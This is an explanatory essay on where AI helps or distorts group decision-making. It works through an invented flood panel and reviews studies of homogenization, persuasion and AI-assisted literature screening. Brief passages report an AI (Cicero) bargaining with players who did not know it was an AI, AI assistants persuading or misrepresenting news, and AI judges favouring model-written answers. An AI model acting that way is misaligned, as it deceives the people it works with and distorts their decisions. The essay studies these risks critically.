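# AI at each stage of group reasoning: where it helps and where it distorts

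## The five stages of group reasoning and how groups fail without AI

Collective reasoning is how a group works out what to believe or do. Juries, hiring committees, research teams, government agencies and citizens' assemblies (groups of ordinary residents convened by a government to advise on policy) all do it. Social psychologists have documented for decades how such groups go wrong, and mathematicians have studied since the eighteenth century when a group should do better than its members. Groups can now use language models (AI systems trained on text that write, summarize and converse) to list options, search for evidence, steer discussions or word conclusions.

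Two reviews applied the older research to these systems. *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence* (Burton, Lopez-Lopez, Hechtlinger et al., 2024), by a team of 28 scientists, describes what groups could gain and lose. According to the Max Planck Society's summary, *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*, the gains include translation and writing help that let more people take part, and support in summarizing opinions and finding consensus. The losses include false consensus. Models learn from what is online, so their answers can omit minority views and leave readers thinking that everyone agrees. *AI for collective intelligence* (Riedl and De Cremer, 2025) sorts the possible help by whether it supports a group's memory, attention or reasoning. Both reviews mostly describe possibilities, and how well experiments support them depends a good deal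 on when a group brings in the AI.

### Five stages in one case

Suppose a river town floods in January, and the council appoints a panel of residents and officials to decide what to do before it floods again. The panel's first job is framing, which means deciding what question to answer, how to word it, and which options to consider. "How high should the new wall be?" and "How can the town cut its flood losses over thirty years?" are both reasonable questions, but only the second allows the panel to consider moving houses. The panel should finish framing with a written question and a list of options, so that the people gathering evidence know what is relevant.

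Gathering evidence comes next. Members or their staff collect river records, insurance claims, engineers' estimates, and reports from towns that built walls and towns that did not. They also talk to residents who saw the water come in. The resulting file should list a source for every item, as well as the places where they looked and found nothing.

Inference means drawing conclusions or forecasts from that file. The panel might conclude that a flood like January's has a one-in-twenty chance of happening again in any year, that it would reach about 90 homes, and that a wall would protect most of them. The panel needs to give its reasoning and degree of doubt for each conclusion, so that a member who disagrees can find the step to dispute.

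In deliberation, members exchange information and reasons and may change their minds. Each has already done some inference alone and knows things that are not in the file. The discussion should give the panel a judgment from each member that takes account of what the others know, and a list of the objections that remain. At the decision stage, the panel combines those judgments by a vote, an average or the chair's sense of members' views, and commits the town to a course of action. Someone should write down the reasons so that people can learn from the choice after the next flood.

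Real panels return to earlier stages. A member who mentions in the fourth meeting that the upstream farmer would sell a water meadow reopens the question of how to frame the problem. Political theorists often use only two phases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) does. In deliberation, people form or revise their judgments, and in aggregation, a voting rule turns those judgments into a decision. The five-stage division is useful here because an AI system can enter the process, and do damage, well before anyone starts to deliberate.

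### Where unaided groups go wrong

Groups typically fail at framing by leaving out an option. If nobody lists the water meadow, the group won't choose it, however carefully it reasons later. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, explains that a shared way of seeing a problem makes communication easier but also means that when one person gets stuck, everyone gets stuck in the same place. He therefore recommends visiting committees and outside consultants, who don't need to be cleverer than the insiders as long as they are moderately capable and see the problem differently.

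When groups gather evidence, they fail by looking mainly for support for the option they already favor. A panel that leans toward building a wall will call the towns where walls held. Everything in the resulting file may be accurate, and a member who reads it carefully will still become more confident in the wall because the file leaves out the towns where walls failed.

Psychologists have a standard laboratory method for studying the remaining stages, the hidden profile, which goes back to work by Stasser and Titus in 1985. In this task, the group can find the best option only if members pool facts that each holds privately, because the facts everyone shares point to a worse option. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) uses an evacuation task similar to the flood case. Four people must choose between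 a city across a bridge, a town through a tunnel, and a hill. All four know that the city and the town have supplies or volunteers ready and that a mudslide has cut the walking trails to the hill. One of them also knows that the river is just below the bridge, another that a dam upstream is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a large fire has blocked that truck. No one can identify the best option alone, but together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel and leave the driveway up the hill.

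The method is useful because the experimenter knows the right answer and exactly which facts each person held. In the human groups that Li and colleagues ran on three such tasks, accuracy was 12.5% before discussion and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites an earlier meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, which found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had full information.

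Groups need to share all their information to find the best option, but sharing it is not enough, partly because people weigh evidence in favor of what they already prefer (motivated inference). In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt tested individuals instead of groups. Participants first received partial information about job candidates, then read the record of a discussion that included all the information. They still hardly ever found the right candidate. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues also attribute this failure to members who stick with a poor first preference because they judge new facts by whether they fit it.

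In deliberation, groups talk about what everyone already knows. More people can bring up a shared fact, and once someone has raised it, others repeat it. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes this bias as the leading explanation in the field. *Making better decisions in groups* gives the example of a grant panel with mixed expertise, whose members may dwell on an applicant's track record, which all of them can judge, and neglect something only one of them understands. Groups can fail this way even when their members' interests don't conflict. In the experiment behind *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, members had the same preferences and earned money for choosing well, but groups still chose the inferior option most of the time.

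The last failure is premature agreement, in which the group commits to an early favorite before anyone has tested it. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a hiring case with four candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favorite hardly ever chose the right candidate, while dissent before the discussion improved the decision. For the flood panel, this means that a show of hands at the first meeting is a bad idea if all the members favor the same option.

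### Why groups can still beat individuals

The case for using a panel despite that record rests mostly on two mathematical results, and the conditions under which they hold are as important as the results themselves.

The French mathematician Condorcet proved the older one in 1785. It applies when a group chooses between two options, one of them correct, and each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others. A majority vote then becomes more reliable as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

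Independence is the condition that fails in practice. A secret ballot stops members from influencing each other's votes, but it does not make the votes independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people who have seen the same witness or learned the same method tend to be right or wrong together even if they never meet. These correlated errors reduce what each extra member can correct. A more realistic version of the theorem allows for shared evidence that sometimes misleads. In that version, larger groups still do better, but their reliability levels off at roughly the probability that the evidence points the right way. The one-sided file would therefore limit a vote by the whole town as well as the panel's.

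Voting also cannot pool facts. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people judge a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each knows one exonerating fact that the others lack. Each counts two facts against the suspect and one in favor, so all three vote guilty. If they had shared what they knew, they would have counted three facts in favor and two against.

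The second result, which Page calls the diversity prediction theorem, concerns estimates instead of votes. When the group's estimate is the plain average of its members' estimates, the group's error equals the average individual error minus the spread of the estimates. Error here means the squared distance from the truth, and spread means the variance of the estimates around their average.

Say three panel members estimate how many homes a repeat flood would reach. They answer 40, 70 and 100, and the truth is 90. Their squared errors are 50² = 2,500, 20² = 400 and 10² = 100, which average 1,000. The group's estimate is the average answer, 70. The three answers lie 30, 0 and 30 away from it, so the spread is (900 + 0 + 900) ÷ 3 = 600. The theorem gives a group error of 1,000 − 600 = 400, which matches the direct calculation, (90 − 70)². The group's error is smaller than its members' average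 error, as it always is when the estimates differ. It is still larger than the error of the best member, who was off by only 10, though a group sometimes does better than its best member. In Page's own data, seven experts' predictions for the 2005 draft in American football, the average error was 137.3, the spread 102.9 and the group's error 34.4, less than half that of the best expert.

Page overstates the case when he concludes that diversity matters just as much as ability. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects that the two play asymmetric roles in the theorem. In the flood example, if the member who said 40 had said 10, the spread would have risen from 600 to 1,400, but the average individual error would have risen to 2,300 and the group's error from 400 to 900. Spread helps when it comes from people who know different things, but it can also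 come from a wild guess.

### The roles AI can take

Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, describe a range of roles for AI, from assistive tool to participating member. Someone running a group process benefits from a more specific description of what the system does and who sees the result.

| Role | What it does for the flood panel | Who sees its output |
|---|---|---|
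| Private assistant | Answers one member's questions and helps that member prepare | That member |
| Shared facilitator | Manages how the panel talks, for instance by prompting quiet members, without arguing for an answer | The whole panel |
| Summarizer | Condenses residents' submissions or an evening's discussion | Often people who never read the originals |
| Mediator | Drafts statements meant to win agreement across a divided panel | The members, who criticize and endorse them |
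| Undisclosed participant | Posts or argues as if it were a resident | Everyone, none of whom know it is an AI |
| Judge | Scores arguments or ranks options | Whoever takes or reviews the decision |

One system can fill several of these roles. The facilitator in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) could summarize, nudge silent members or play devil's advocate, privately for some groups and publicly for others. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) describes the best-known mediator, the Habermas Machine. Participants submit opinions and critiques, one model drafts group statements, and a second model picks the drafts that people are likely to endorse. *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra, 2025) recounts a case of undisclosed participation, in which Cicero, an AI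 built for the negotiation game Diplomacy, bargained with human players who did not know it was an AI.

Using AI as a judge calls for particular caution. Zaghouani cites CounselBench, a 2025 benchmark with 2,000 expert evaluations, in which AI judges consistently overrated answers written by models and overlooked safety problems. Groups made up entirely of AI agents also suffer from the hidden profile problem. Li and colleagues tested 15 models, all now well behind the frontier, and found that groups of agents reached 30.1% accuracy, while single agents given all the facts reached 80.7%.

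### Persuasion and homogenization are separate risks

Persuasion changes people's attitudes whether or not the claim is true. A persuasion effect is the change in attitude that a message or conversation causes, measured against a control group and reported in percentage points or standard deviations. Homogenization is a loss of variety across people's ideas, wording, methods or errors because they use the same or similar models. Persuasion and homogenization can occur together or separately, as the three estimates of 40, 70 and 100 homes show.

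Suppose an AI persuades each member that January was unusual, and each cuts their estimate by 20. The answers are now 20, 50 and 80. The group's estimate has dropped from 70 to 50, and its squared error has risen from 400 to 1,600. The spread is still 600, because the AI has persuaded the members without homogenizing their answers. A chair who checked only for healthy disagreement would therefore miss the problem.

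Now suppose instead that each member, before forming a view, asks the same model for a figure and writes down its answer, 70. The panel's average is the same as it would have been without the model, but the spread has fallen to zero. The members' average error has fallen from 1,000 to 400, so they look much better when tested individually. The panel's own error is still 400, and it no longer hears from the member who would have said 100, who was nearest the truth and might have had good reasons. Had the model answered 60, the members' average error would still have fallen slightly, from 1,000 to 900, but the panel's error would have more than doubled, from 400 to 900. In Condorcet's terms, the model is a common cause that correlates the members' errors even though nobody has argued for anything.

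### Telling help from harm

Whether AI "improves group decisions" usually depends on what it is compared with. In Li and colleagues' study of human groups without AI, discussion tripled members' accuracy compared with their own first choices, but the groups were still more than a third less accurate than people who had all the facts. The choice of baseline matters in trials of AI too. Córdova and colleagues compared AI facilitation with no facilitation, which is a sensible baseline for the many meetings that have no facilitator, but their result doesn't show whether a town should replace a trained human facilitator with AI.

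It also matters what the researchers measured, because answers can be scored for accuracy only if the question has a right answer. "How many homes would flood?" has one, and "Which plan loses the least money over thirty years?" might, but "What should we do about the river?" has none until the panel decides on its goals. This is another reason to write the question down at the start.

Where no right answer is available, researchers often measure agreement by how many members converge or endorse a statement. Agreement can be valuable in itself, since a town has to live with its decision, but it is poor evidence of quality. The three people who voted guilty, for example, agreed completely. More than 56% of participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators, but Zaghouani, drawing on several critics of the system, argues that endorsement is not a sufficient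 measure because people must also be able to trace and contest how a statement represents them.

Satisfaction is even weaker evidence. Members who missed the decisive fact don't know they missed it, and they probably enjoy a friendly discussion of familiar facts that ends on time. In the trial by Córdova and colleagues, groups with AI facilitation found the right candidate 56.5% of the time and groups without it 32.6%, yet both rated their discussions about the same, including how well they had pooled information. Participants also clearly preferred the shared facilitator to the private one, although groups using each made the same number of correct decisions, 26 out of 46.

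## Choosing the question and the options

Córdova and colleagues supplied both the question and the list of candidates in their trial. Most real groups have to write these themselves, and what they write limits every later stage. Framing involves setting the scope, wording the question, listing the options and choosing the criteria for comparing them.

For the flood panel, scope means deciding whether to consider only the town's riverbank or the whole valley, and the next five years or the next thirty. A question about the height of a wall obviously excludes other options, but even asking how to protect the houses by the river rules out moving them. The list of options should include doing nothing, as well as ideas that most members dislike. Criteria might include cost, the number of homes flooded and who pays. The panel should set them at this stage, because once it has a favorite, it can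 pick the criteria its favorite meets.

AI could assist with all of this. *Towards AI Agents Supported Research Problem Formulation* (Pereira, Mendez and Baldassarre, 2025) describes how this might work for a software research team. An AI system would help draft a description of the problem, its context, the people it affects and the questions to study. When researchers and practitioners met to discuss the draft, the AI would supply comparable cases, and later it would point out inconsistencies and suggest further questions. It would also simulate how a technical lead, a data scientist and a product manager might rate the problem's value, feasibility and applicability. The paper works through one imagined scenario and tests nothing, so it is useful as a list of tasks but not as evidence that AI does them well. The order of work is also debatable, because the AI helps write the description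 before the team has consulted any practitioners.

### Whose ideas come first

The main choice at this stage is whether members write down their own ideas before or after they see the AI's. *Timing Matters* (2025) reports an experiment with 60 writers, in which one group used a language model from the start and the other only after thinking alone. The early users' ideas overlapped more with the model's (0.899 against 0.648 on the study's similarity score). They also wrote fewer ideas (3.9 on average against 5.6), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The diversity of participants' ideas did not differ significantly between the groups. A member who starts with the AI may therefore hand in a list that looks as varied as anyone's, and the problem would show only when someone compares several members' lists and finds the AI's ideas in all of them.

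This is a form of anchoring, in which an early suggestion pulls later thinking toward it. Suppose an AI gives the flood panel a list of six kinds of flood defense. Members can add a seventh or combine two and feel they are making progress, but the tidy list looks complete, and nothing on it prompts them to think about farmland upstream.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the panel has ten members, each with a 10% chance of thinking of the water meadow unaided. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If reading the AI's list first cuts each member's chance to 3%, the panel's chance falls to 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. If the AI itself has a 50% chance of listing the meadow, a panel that reads its list first has the meadow among its options 63% of the time, slightly less often than a panel with no AI. If the members write their own lists before reading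 the AI's, the figure rises to 83%.

An option left off the list is hard to add later because each later stage builds on the list, and staff gather evidence about the options already on it. By the time a member mentions the water meadow at the fourth meeting, staff have drawings, an engineer's estimate and a cost per home for the wall, but nothing for the meadow. Members who already prefer the wall are also likely to discount new facts that favor the meadow.

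*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) connects this problem to earlier research on collective problem solving, in which groups did better when they kept several independently generated solutions under consideration for a while. Limiting contact between subgroups helped them do this. Dong and Yakura compare relying on one family of models to putting everyone in full contact with the same persuasive neighbor.

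### Ten brainstorming workshops

Members of a real group talk to each other as well as to the AI. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, studied this in ten in-person workshops with 54 participants. Each team listed the benefits and risks of a planned AI product and proposed ways to reduce the risks. Some teams assessed a chatbot companion, which is easy for most people to imagine using. Others assessed a system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants. Half the teams had an AI tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 beside their shared whiteboard. People who worked in law or AI engineering then rated every item.

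For the chatbot, teams with AI produced 242 items, about 48% more than the 163 from teams without it. Raters also found the AI teams' items more plausible, more likely and easier to apply. The proposed remedies gained most in plausibility, scoring 3.94 out of 5 with AI and 3.31 without. For the kidney system, the paper's results table lists 138 items with AI and 98 without, an increase of 41%, but its text gives the increase as 22%. The ratings for the kidney system hardly differed. The risks the AI teams listed were more specific to the product and their remedies were somewhat more effective, but the benefits they listed were less specific.

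Govers and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the teams knew. People can recognize a good suggestion about chatbots and build on it, but few can do that for transplant allocation. This is plausible, and it would mean that the flood panel gets the least help from AI on hydrology, where it might want the most. But the evidence is thin. The researchers used three brainstorming methods for the chatbot and two for the kidney system, each with and without AI, which makes ten combinations for ten workshops. One unusually able team could therefore account for much of a difference. The study also used GPT-4.1, which is well behind current models.

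The workshops don't show whether AI makes options more alike. Raters found little difference in how novel each item was, but they did not check whether separate teams with AI had arrived at the same items. Govers and colleagues did notice that the risks people suggested were more often about whole systems and long periods, while the AI's were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do.

Members of the chatbot teams with AI also felt less anxious about the product, more in control, and more willing to recommend it to a friend (2.74 out of 5, against 1.97 without AI). Govers and colleagues count this as an improvement. It could equally be a bad sign, because the members' job was to find risks, and a reassuring assistant may make them worse at it.

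Govers and colleagues recommend that an AI tool give hints at first, help group and refine ideas later, and make concrete proposals only toward the end. In earlier design workshops, a version of their tool posted its own ideas every five to seven minutes, and participants called it intrusive and "patronising". The final version responded only on request, and during early brainstorming it suggested areas to think about instead of complete ideas. Teams used it mostly when they ran out of ideas or time, and fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from it. One participant noted that people became "less critical of what the tool said" under time pressure. The study did not compare hints with solutions in otherwise similar teams, so the advice is based more on what participants preferred than on what produced better lists.

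### Why scientists can publish more on fewer topics

Unlike a committee, which frames one question at a time, a scientific field frames thousands, with nobody in charge of the whole list. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for narrowing at that scale in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. They analyzed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model they trained to recognize AI methods classified about 311,000 of these papers (0.75%) as AI research.

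Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. To measure the range of topics, the researchers converted each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew batches of AI-assisted papers and batches of other papers, and measured how wide an area each batch covered. The AI batches were 4.63% narrower at the median. The gap appeared in all six sciences studied, and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

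Engagement between scientists was also 22% lower around AI research. Hao and colleagues measured engagement by how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite each other. A lower rate means that more people work on the same popular topic without responding to one another, a pattern the researchers call "lonely crowds".

Scientists can publish more while topics narrow because the first figure measures each person's output and the second measures the range of topics across everyone's work. Imagine ten geologists who each publish one paper a year, all on different rock formations. AI lets each of them publish three, but only on the two formations with enough data, so they all switch to those. Together they now publish thirty papers a year, and no one studies the other eight formations. Real fields narrowed far less than this, but Hao and colleagues found a similar mechanism. The amount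 of available data was closely related to where scientists used AI, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority were almost unrelated to it.

The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers. AI papers were under 1% of the total, so the figure doesn't mean that science as a whole now covers 4.63% fewer topics.

The design also cannot show that AI caused these differences. Productive scientists may simply adopt AI sooner. The advantage persisted when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Topics with plentiful data might also attract both AI and many researchers, in which case some narrowing would have happened anyway. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully identify the causal link. Most of their data also predates chatbots. The most common methods included statistical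 classifiers and neural networks for analyzing images, which scientists typically use after they have chosen a question. A language model that suggests the question could narrow a field in a different way. Hao and colleagues describe their results for the years since 2023 as preliminary.

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) examined 227 million works, including the social sciences and humanities, and again found that AI-based research was concentrated on fewer topics. This research was cited more than other research, but in most fields a larger share of it was retracted, so the extra citations are poor evidence of higher quality.

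In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) report a more favorable result from over a million publications. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for creativity. The researchers define creativity as novelty plus usefulness, and they measure usefulness by citations. Papers that applied existing AI tools scored higher mostly because they combined known ideas in unusual ways. Papers that adapted AI to a field's own problems more often introduced new terms. These results are compatible with the narrowing, because all thirty geology papers could combine ideas in new ways and still be about two formations. Citations may also overstate the usefulness of AI papers, given what Castro-Torres and colleagues found.

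Ding and colleagues also cite evidence that AI-assisted grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health were more likely to win funding but less distinct from earlier research. This evidence bears more directly on framing, because applicants choose a research question when they write a proposal.

The effect may also change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Gans in which moderately capable AI makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, so scientists stay there. They pursue more novel research only when AI is capable enough. If these models are right, decades of data on older tools are a weak guide to the effects of current ones.

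### Do language models give everyone the same ideas?

A language model could narrow a group's options more directly, by making the same suggestions to every member. This concern comes from experiments with individual writers. Dong and Yakura summarize three from 2024, in which people's work became more alike after they received ideas from a model, brainstormed with one or wrote with one. In the story-writing experiment, by Doshi and Hauser, AI ideas made individual stories more creative but also more similar to one another.

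Having members use different models may not be much of a remedy. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Artificial Hivemind* that combining several models may not produce real variety. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They scored how similar the responses were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated texts score near 0 and identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, models mostly wrote that time is a river, or sometimes a weaver.

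In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues rechecked this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They largely reproduced the similarity scores but disputed the interpretation. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with those of responses to different requests, which average about 0.11. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and a format, so they would score far above 0.11 whoever wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed comparing the scores with those of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The share above 0.8 was two to three times as high in the original data, so some convergence remains, but less than the original comparison suggested.

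Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted the metaphors by what they compared time to. In new responses from 15 models, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver, and a few used rarer images such as a glacier or a candle. In responses from the original study's models, 90.2% mentioned a river. These results refute an early description of the responses as two clusters, and a revised version of the Hivemind paper has softened that wording. The models still don't look very varied, though, because a large majority of responses use the same image.

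Of the 37 images in the new responses, 26 appeared only where a model offered several metaphors at once, so a group that asks for a long list may see options it would miss if it asked only for the single best answer. Rewording the request had a more limited effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid what most models would write, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

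Neither study compared models' answers with people's, and people also say that time is a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but left the responses out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Researchers also disagree about where the sameness comes from, which affects who can fix it. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, cites several studies that attribute the loss of variety to the later training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace it to the base model. They found that four open models already gave very similar answers after learning to follow instructions, before any training on preferences. That result relies on the similarity scores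 that Schaeffer and colleagues criticize, but a second experiment counted ideas directly. The researchers taught a base model the form of a metaphor, using no examples about time, and it still favored one image for time. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich did not change that image, and the model used a river in 48% of its metaphors. Changing the image took five to seven copies of such an example.

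Fortier and colleagues doubt that changes made after the base model is trained will be enough to restore variety, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues stress how much a different request can do. These views are partly compatible, because a better request can draw out rare ideas that a model already has but can't supply ones it lacks.

Dong and Yakura's experiment provides the missing human comparison, at least for one task. They asked 644 people, about half of them native English speakers, for metaphors about experiences such as a boring class or a messy room. One group worked alone. A second saw five AI-written metaphors before writing each of their own. A third wrote their own metaphors and got AI help only in explaining them. Dong and Yakura scored how close each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same subject in the same group, so a shared topic could not explain the differences.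 Lower scores mean more variety. Native speakers scored 0.421 alone, 0.457 with AI ideas and 0.426 with AI explanations. Only the rise with AI ideas was statistically significant.

The metaphors became less varied when AI supplied ideas, but not when it helped with explanations. That help did make the wording more alike. These results support having people produce the ideas, though the experiment did not test hints. A separate problem is that writing assistants can shift their users' attitudes.

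Without AI, people writing in a second language produced more varied metaphors than native speakers. The difference was no longer detectable when both groups received AI ideas, but it remained when AI helped only with explanations. Variety appeared greatest when people worked with the AI in their own language and it translated their answers, although the evidence for this is weaker.

The experiment also helps explain why people might choose the method that narrows the group's ideas. Independent raters found metaphors more apt when writers had received AI ideas, so each writer had a reason to use those ideas. However, novelty increased mostly in the weakest metaphors, and the best ones improved little.

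Dong and Yakura then tested whether AI could replace the participants. They had three models write as each participant, using the person's age, education, language and other details. Every simulated set was less varied than every human set, including the one with AI ideas, and the best model reached only 75% of the variety of people working alone. This is a reason to be careful with the simulated stakeholders that Pereira and colleagues propose. A simulated farmer may raise reasonable objections, but ten simulated farmers will probably differ less than ten real ones.

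There is now fairly good evidence that AI-supplied ideas make people's ideas more alike in short creative tasks. None of these studies followed the ideas through to a committee's decision, and a flood panel needs a few workable options, not hundreds of original images. Rios-Sialer argues that diversity is meaningful only relative to a context. Five differently worded proposals for a wall count as one idea if the panel wants alternatives to building, but as five if it has already decided to build.

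### Practical choices and signs of a narrow frame

The flood panel's chair could start by describing what happened in January without proposing any solutions. Working alone, each member would then write a version of the question and a list of options in whatever language they think in. AI can translate or tidy these lists, but the chair should keep the originals.

The panel can then ask the AI what it has missed, such as people, places or periods of time, before requesting a long list of options in two or three different wordings. Trying a second model takes little effort, but if both suggest a wall, the panel shouldn't count that as two independent opinions, because the models' answers may be correlated, which also weakens a vote. AI can also group similar options, provided that a member checks the groups against the originals. If the panel marks which options came from the AI, it can more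 easily see later how much of the list depends on them. For technical parts of the question, someone who knows the river should also review the list.

This order takes time, and sometimes one overworked official has to write the list alone. In that case, starting with an AI's list may well widen the range of options.

Before gathering evidence, a group can easily check for some signs that its framing has become too narrow. These signs don't prove that an option is missing, but each is a reason to spend another half hour on the list of options.

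| Sign | What to try |
|---|---|
| The question names a solution, as in "How high should the wall be?" | Rewrite it around the result the town wants, and see whether new options appear |
| Every option is a version of the same approach | Ask for options that rule that approach out |
| Members' separate lists share phrases or follow the same order | Ask who consulted an AI first, and get new lists from a few people who haven't |
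| No option on the final list came from only one member | Look through the original lists for ideas that disappeared in grouping |
| Every option already has plenty of data behind it | Ask what the panel would consider if data were no obstacle |
| The list has barely changed since the AI produced it | Show it to people who live or farm by the river, and ask what is missing |

The panel should also agree at the start on how to admit late options. It could set aside staff time to gather basic evidence on any option that, say, two members want to add. The water meadow would then have at least a rough cost and a map when the panel compares it with the wall.

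## Finding and checking published evidence

With a written question and a list of options, the flood panel can start to find out what others already know. Reviewing published evidence takes five steps. A search collects documents that might be relevant, and screening removes the ones that aren't. Extraction takes facts and figures from the documents that remain, and synthesis combines them into one account. Checking then compares each claim in that account with its source. Researchers call the result a systematic review when they follow a written plan for all five steps so that others can repeat the work.

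AI can help with each step separately, or a chatbot can do all the steps at once and return a finished paragraph with links. The second way is quicker, but when the paragraph is wrong, the reader can't tell whether the search missed a report, the summary misstated one, or a report was itself wrong.

### Searching and screening

A language model helps with searching mainly by suggesting other terms for the same thing. Reports relevant to the panel's flood wall may use the words levee, dike or embankment, and a clerk who types only "flood wall" will miss them. Models can also turn a plain question into the query format that a research database requires.

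Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Observing the Conduct of Systematic Reviews with Generative AI Support*, watched ten doctoral students in software engineering pilot systematic reviews, partly by hand and partly with ChatGPT. The students worked in three groups for one day. ChatGPT helped them start sooner, gave them more alternatives and made problems with their methods easier to see. But they delegated too much to it, checked its answers superficially, and drifted from doing the review to operating the tool.

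Each group was supposed to write a search by hand, run it, and then run the AI's version. But the groups mixed the two, and some started with the AI. Ribeiro and Hida wanted to describe how the students worked, so they did not score the searches or the screening decisions. A panel therefore can't use their report to judge whether AI finds more of the relevant literature. The original plan is still worth copying, because comparing the two searches shows what the AI added and what it dropped.

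An incomplete search is hard to notice because its results page looks like that of a complete one. It can also lead an AI to make a false statement. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes someone asking the AI search tool Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on a Georgian broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not. If an AI tells the flood panel that there are no reports of walls failing, staff should ask where it looked.

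For screening, the panel gives the AI its criteria, and the AI keeps or rejects each document after reading the title and summary. Its decisions are usually compared with those of a careful person who has read the same documents. In this invented example, a search returns 1,000 documents, of which 50 are relevant, and the AI sorts them as follows.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
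| AI keeps | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| AI rejects | 5 | 905 | 910 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of relevant documents that the AI keeps, here 45 ÷ 50, or 90%. Precision is the share of kept documents that are relevant, 45 ÷ 90, or 50%. Accuracy is the share of all documents sorted correctly, (45 + 905) ÷ 1,000, or 95%. A vendor might prefer to quote accuracy, but a program that rejected every document would also be 95% accurate, and its recall would be zero.

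Low precision wastes time, though if a staff member needs five minutes to discard each irrelevant document, the 45 extra ones take just under four hours. Low recall may have no effect or may change the decision, and the panel won't know which, because nobody reads the rejected documents. Suppose 40 of the 50 relevant reports come from towns where walls held and 10 from towns where they failed. If the five missing reports are all about failures, perhaps because insurers wrote them in unfamiliar terms, the share of failures in the file drops from 20% to 11%. So a panel should usually use loose screening criteria and accept the extra reading.

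Reading a sample of the documents the AI rejected can easily miss relevant ones. If five of 910 rejected reports were relevant, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them 56% of the time. A better test is to take a dozen reports that members already know to be relevant, including some that support each side, and see whether the AI keeps them.

A second AI screener helps only if it misses different reports from the first. If two models each keep 90% of the relevant reports and their misses are unrelated, keeping every report that either model selects raises the share to 99%, but it stays at 90% if both miss the same ones. Screening also can't recover reports that the search never found. If a search finds 80% of the relevant reports and screening keeps 90% of those, the panel gets 72% of the relevant reports.

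### Extraction and synthesis

A false item in the file is easier to catch than a missing one, because a reader can compare it with its source. *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (European Broadcasting Union, 2025) reports a large comparison of this kind, organized by the union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue, meaning something that could materially mislead a reader, in 45% of the answers. They found serious sourcing problems, such as a missing or misleading attribution, in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%.

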